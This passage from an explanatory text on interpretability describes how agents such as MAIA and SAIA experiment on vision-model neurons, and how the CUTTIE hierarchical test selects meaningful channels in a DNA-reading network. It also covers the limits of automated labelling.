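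An agent can run experiments instead of relying only on the images it receives. The best known is MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024. *AnyBottle* (2026) publishes the instructions for a compact version that runs on a local vision-language model. The agent can retrieve the most activating photographs, generate new pictures, edit existing ones, and measure the neuron's activation on each. For instance, it could paint out the red dot on the bird's head and see whether the activation falls, which a person can't determine just by looking at photographs. After at most 25 rounds, the agent has to give a description and a short label.

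Such experiments are slow and expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran MAIA with GPT-4o on 100 neurons from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, which cost about $65 and $116, respectively. MAIA produced no description for about 10 and 20 of these neurons, respectively, on the first attempt. Open models available at the time failed because they couldn't write working code or lost track of the images. *AnyBottle* indicates that local models can now run the procedure, but its instructions aren't evidence that the labels are good.

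MAIA's experiments measure activation. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, a similar agent that instead measures the model's output, such as the score for "teddy bear". After reaching a conclusion, SAIA predicts the scores for new pictures and starts again if the real scores differ too much. This tests what the model as a whole relies on. An agent could do the same for a single channel by measuring how the output changes when that channel is off, which would come closer to identifying what the channel is used for than any of the labellers above.

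### Statistical tests in a genomic network

In some fields, people can't interpret a heatmap by looking at it. A network that reads DNA learns motifs, short patterns of letters to which regulatory proteins bind, and few people would recognize one by sight. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing (2026)*, published in October, uses statistical tests to decide which channels of such a network are worth examining. The method, CUTTIE, has three steps:

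1. Give every channel a score on each input, either its activation or its CRP relevance for each class.
2. Arrange the channels of a layer in a tree, with strongly correlated channels on the same branch.
3. Test the whole layer, then its branches, and continue down a branch only if the test above it succeeded.

Each test asks whether a group's scores carry information about the measured outcome that the rest of the layer lacks. For a group $C$ in a layer of $M$ channels, the p-value has to satisfy

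$$p_C \leq \alpha\,\frac{|C|}{M}$$

In a layer of 100 channels with $\alpha = 0.05$, the limit is 0.05 for the whole layer, 0.005 for a group of ten and 0.0005 for a single channel. If the individual tests are valid, these limits keep the probability of any false selection in the layer at or below 5%.

In simulations with 32 artificial channels whose role was known, the test's rate of false selections stayed close to 5%. Selecting the channels with the highest average relevance included at least one wrong channel almost every time and found only about half of the right ones. Many of the wrong channels were shortcuts, which the network used although they carried no information about the outcome beyond what the other channels provided. High relevance therefore doesn't prove that a channel has learned something true. However, someone debugging the network may want to find these shortcuts, and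 the test would tend to discard them.

The researchers then applied CUTTIE with CRP scores to a network that predicts how accessible a stretch of DNA is in 12 cell types of the zebrafish embryo. CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 channels in five layers. Software extracted a pattern from each channel's CRP maps and looked it up in JASPAR, a public database of motifs. Several matches agreed with known biology, such as the motif of the protein GATA2 for endoderm cells. This is a meaningful check because the network received no motifs during training.

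The tests thus replace judgement by eye in choosing channels, but people still need it to establish what a channel means. The paper calls the maps and the motif matching descriptive and gives no error guarantee for them. The names come from a database, as they come from Broden's list in Network Dissection, so a motif missing from the database can't be named. The method has not yet been tried on images.

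### What a person still has to do

Programs now collect, crop and mask the images automatically, and they find a reasonable word for many channels in late layers that respond to objects. They are much less reliable for colours and textures in early layers. Somebody also has to set the word lists, thresholds and numbers of groups that determine how general a label is and whether the images are treated as one concept or several. These settings make the decisions repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

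Unexpected features are the hardest to identify automatically, at least for methods that work from a list of valid and suspicious features. The list contains only what its author thought of, and in the "ox" example the channels for palm trees and watermarks initially matched nothing on it. A program could flag those channels for inspection, but a person recognized what they showed. Captioners and language models don't need a fixed list, but their labels are harder to verify.

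These labellers could also use relevance instead of activation. CLIP-Dissect needs only one number per image, which could be a channel's relevance, and the captioners could describe images chosen by RelMax. The resulting labels would describe the images in which a channel matters most to the output, and researchers could compare them with the activation-based labels for the same channel.
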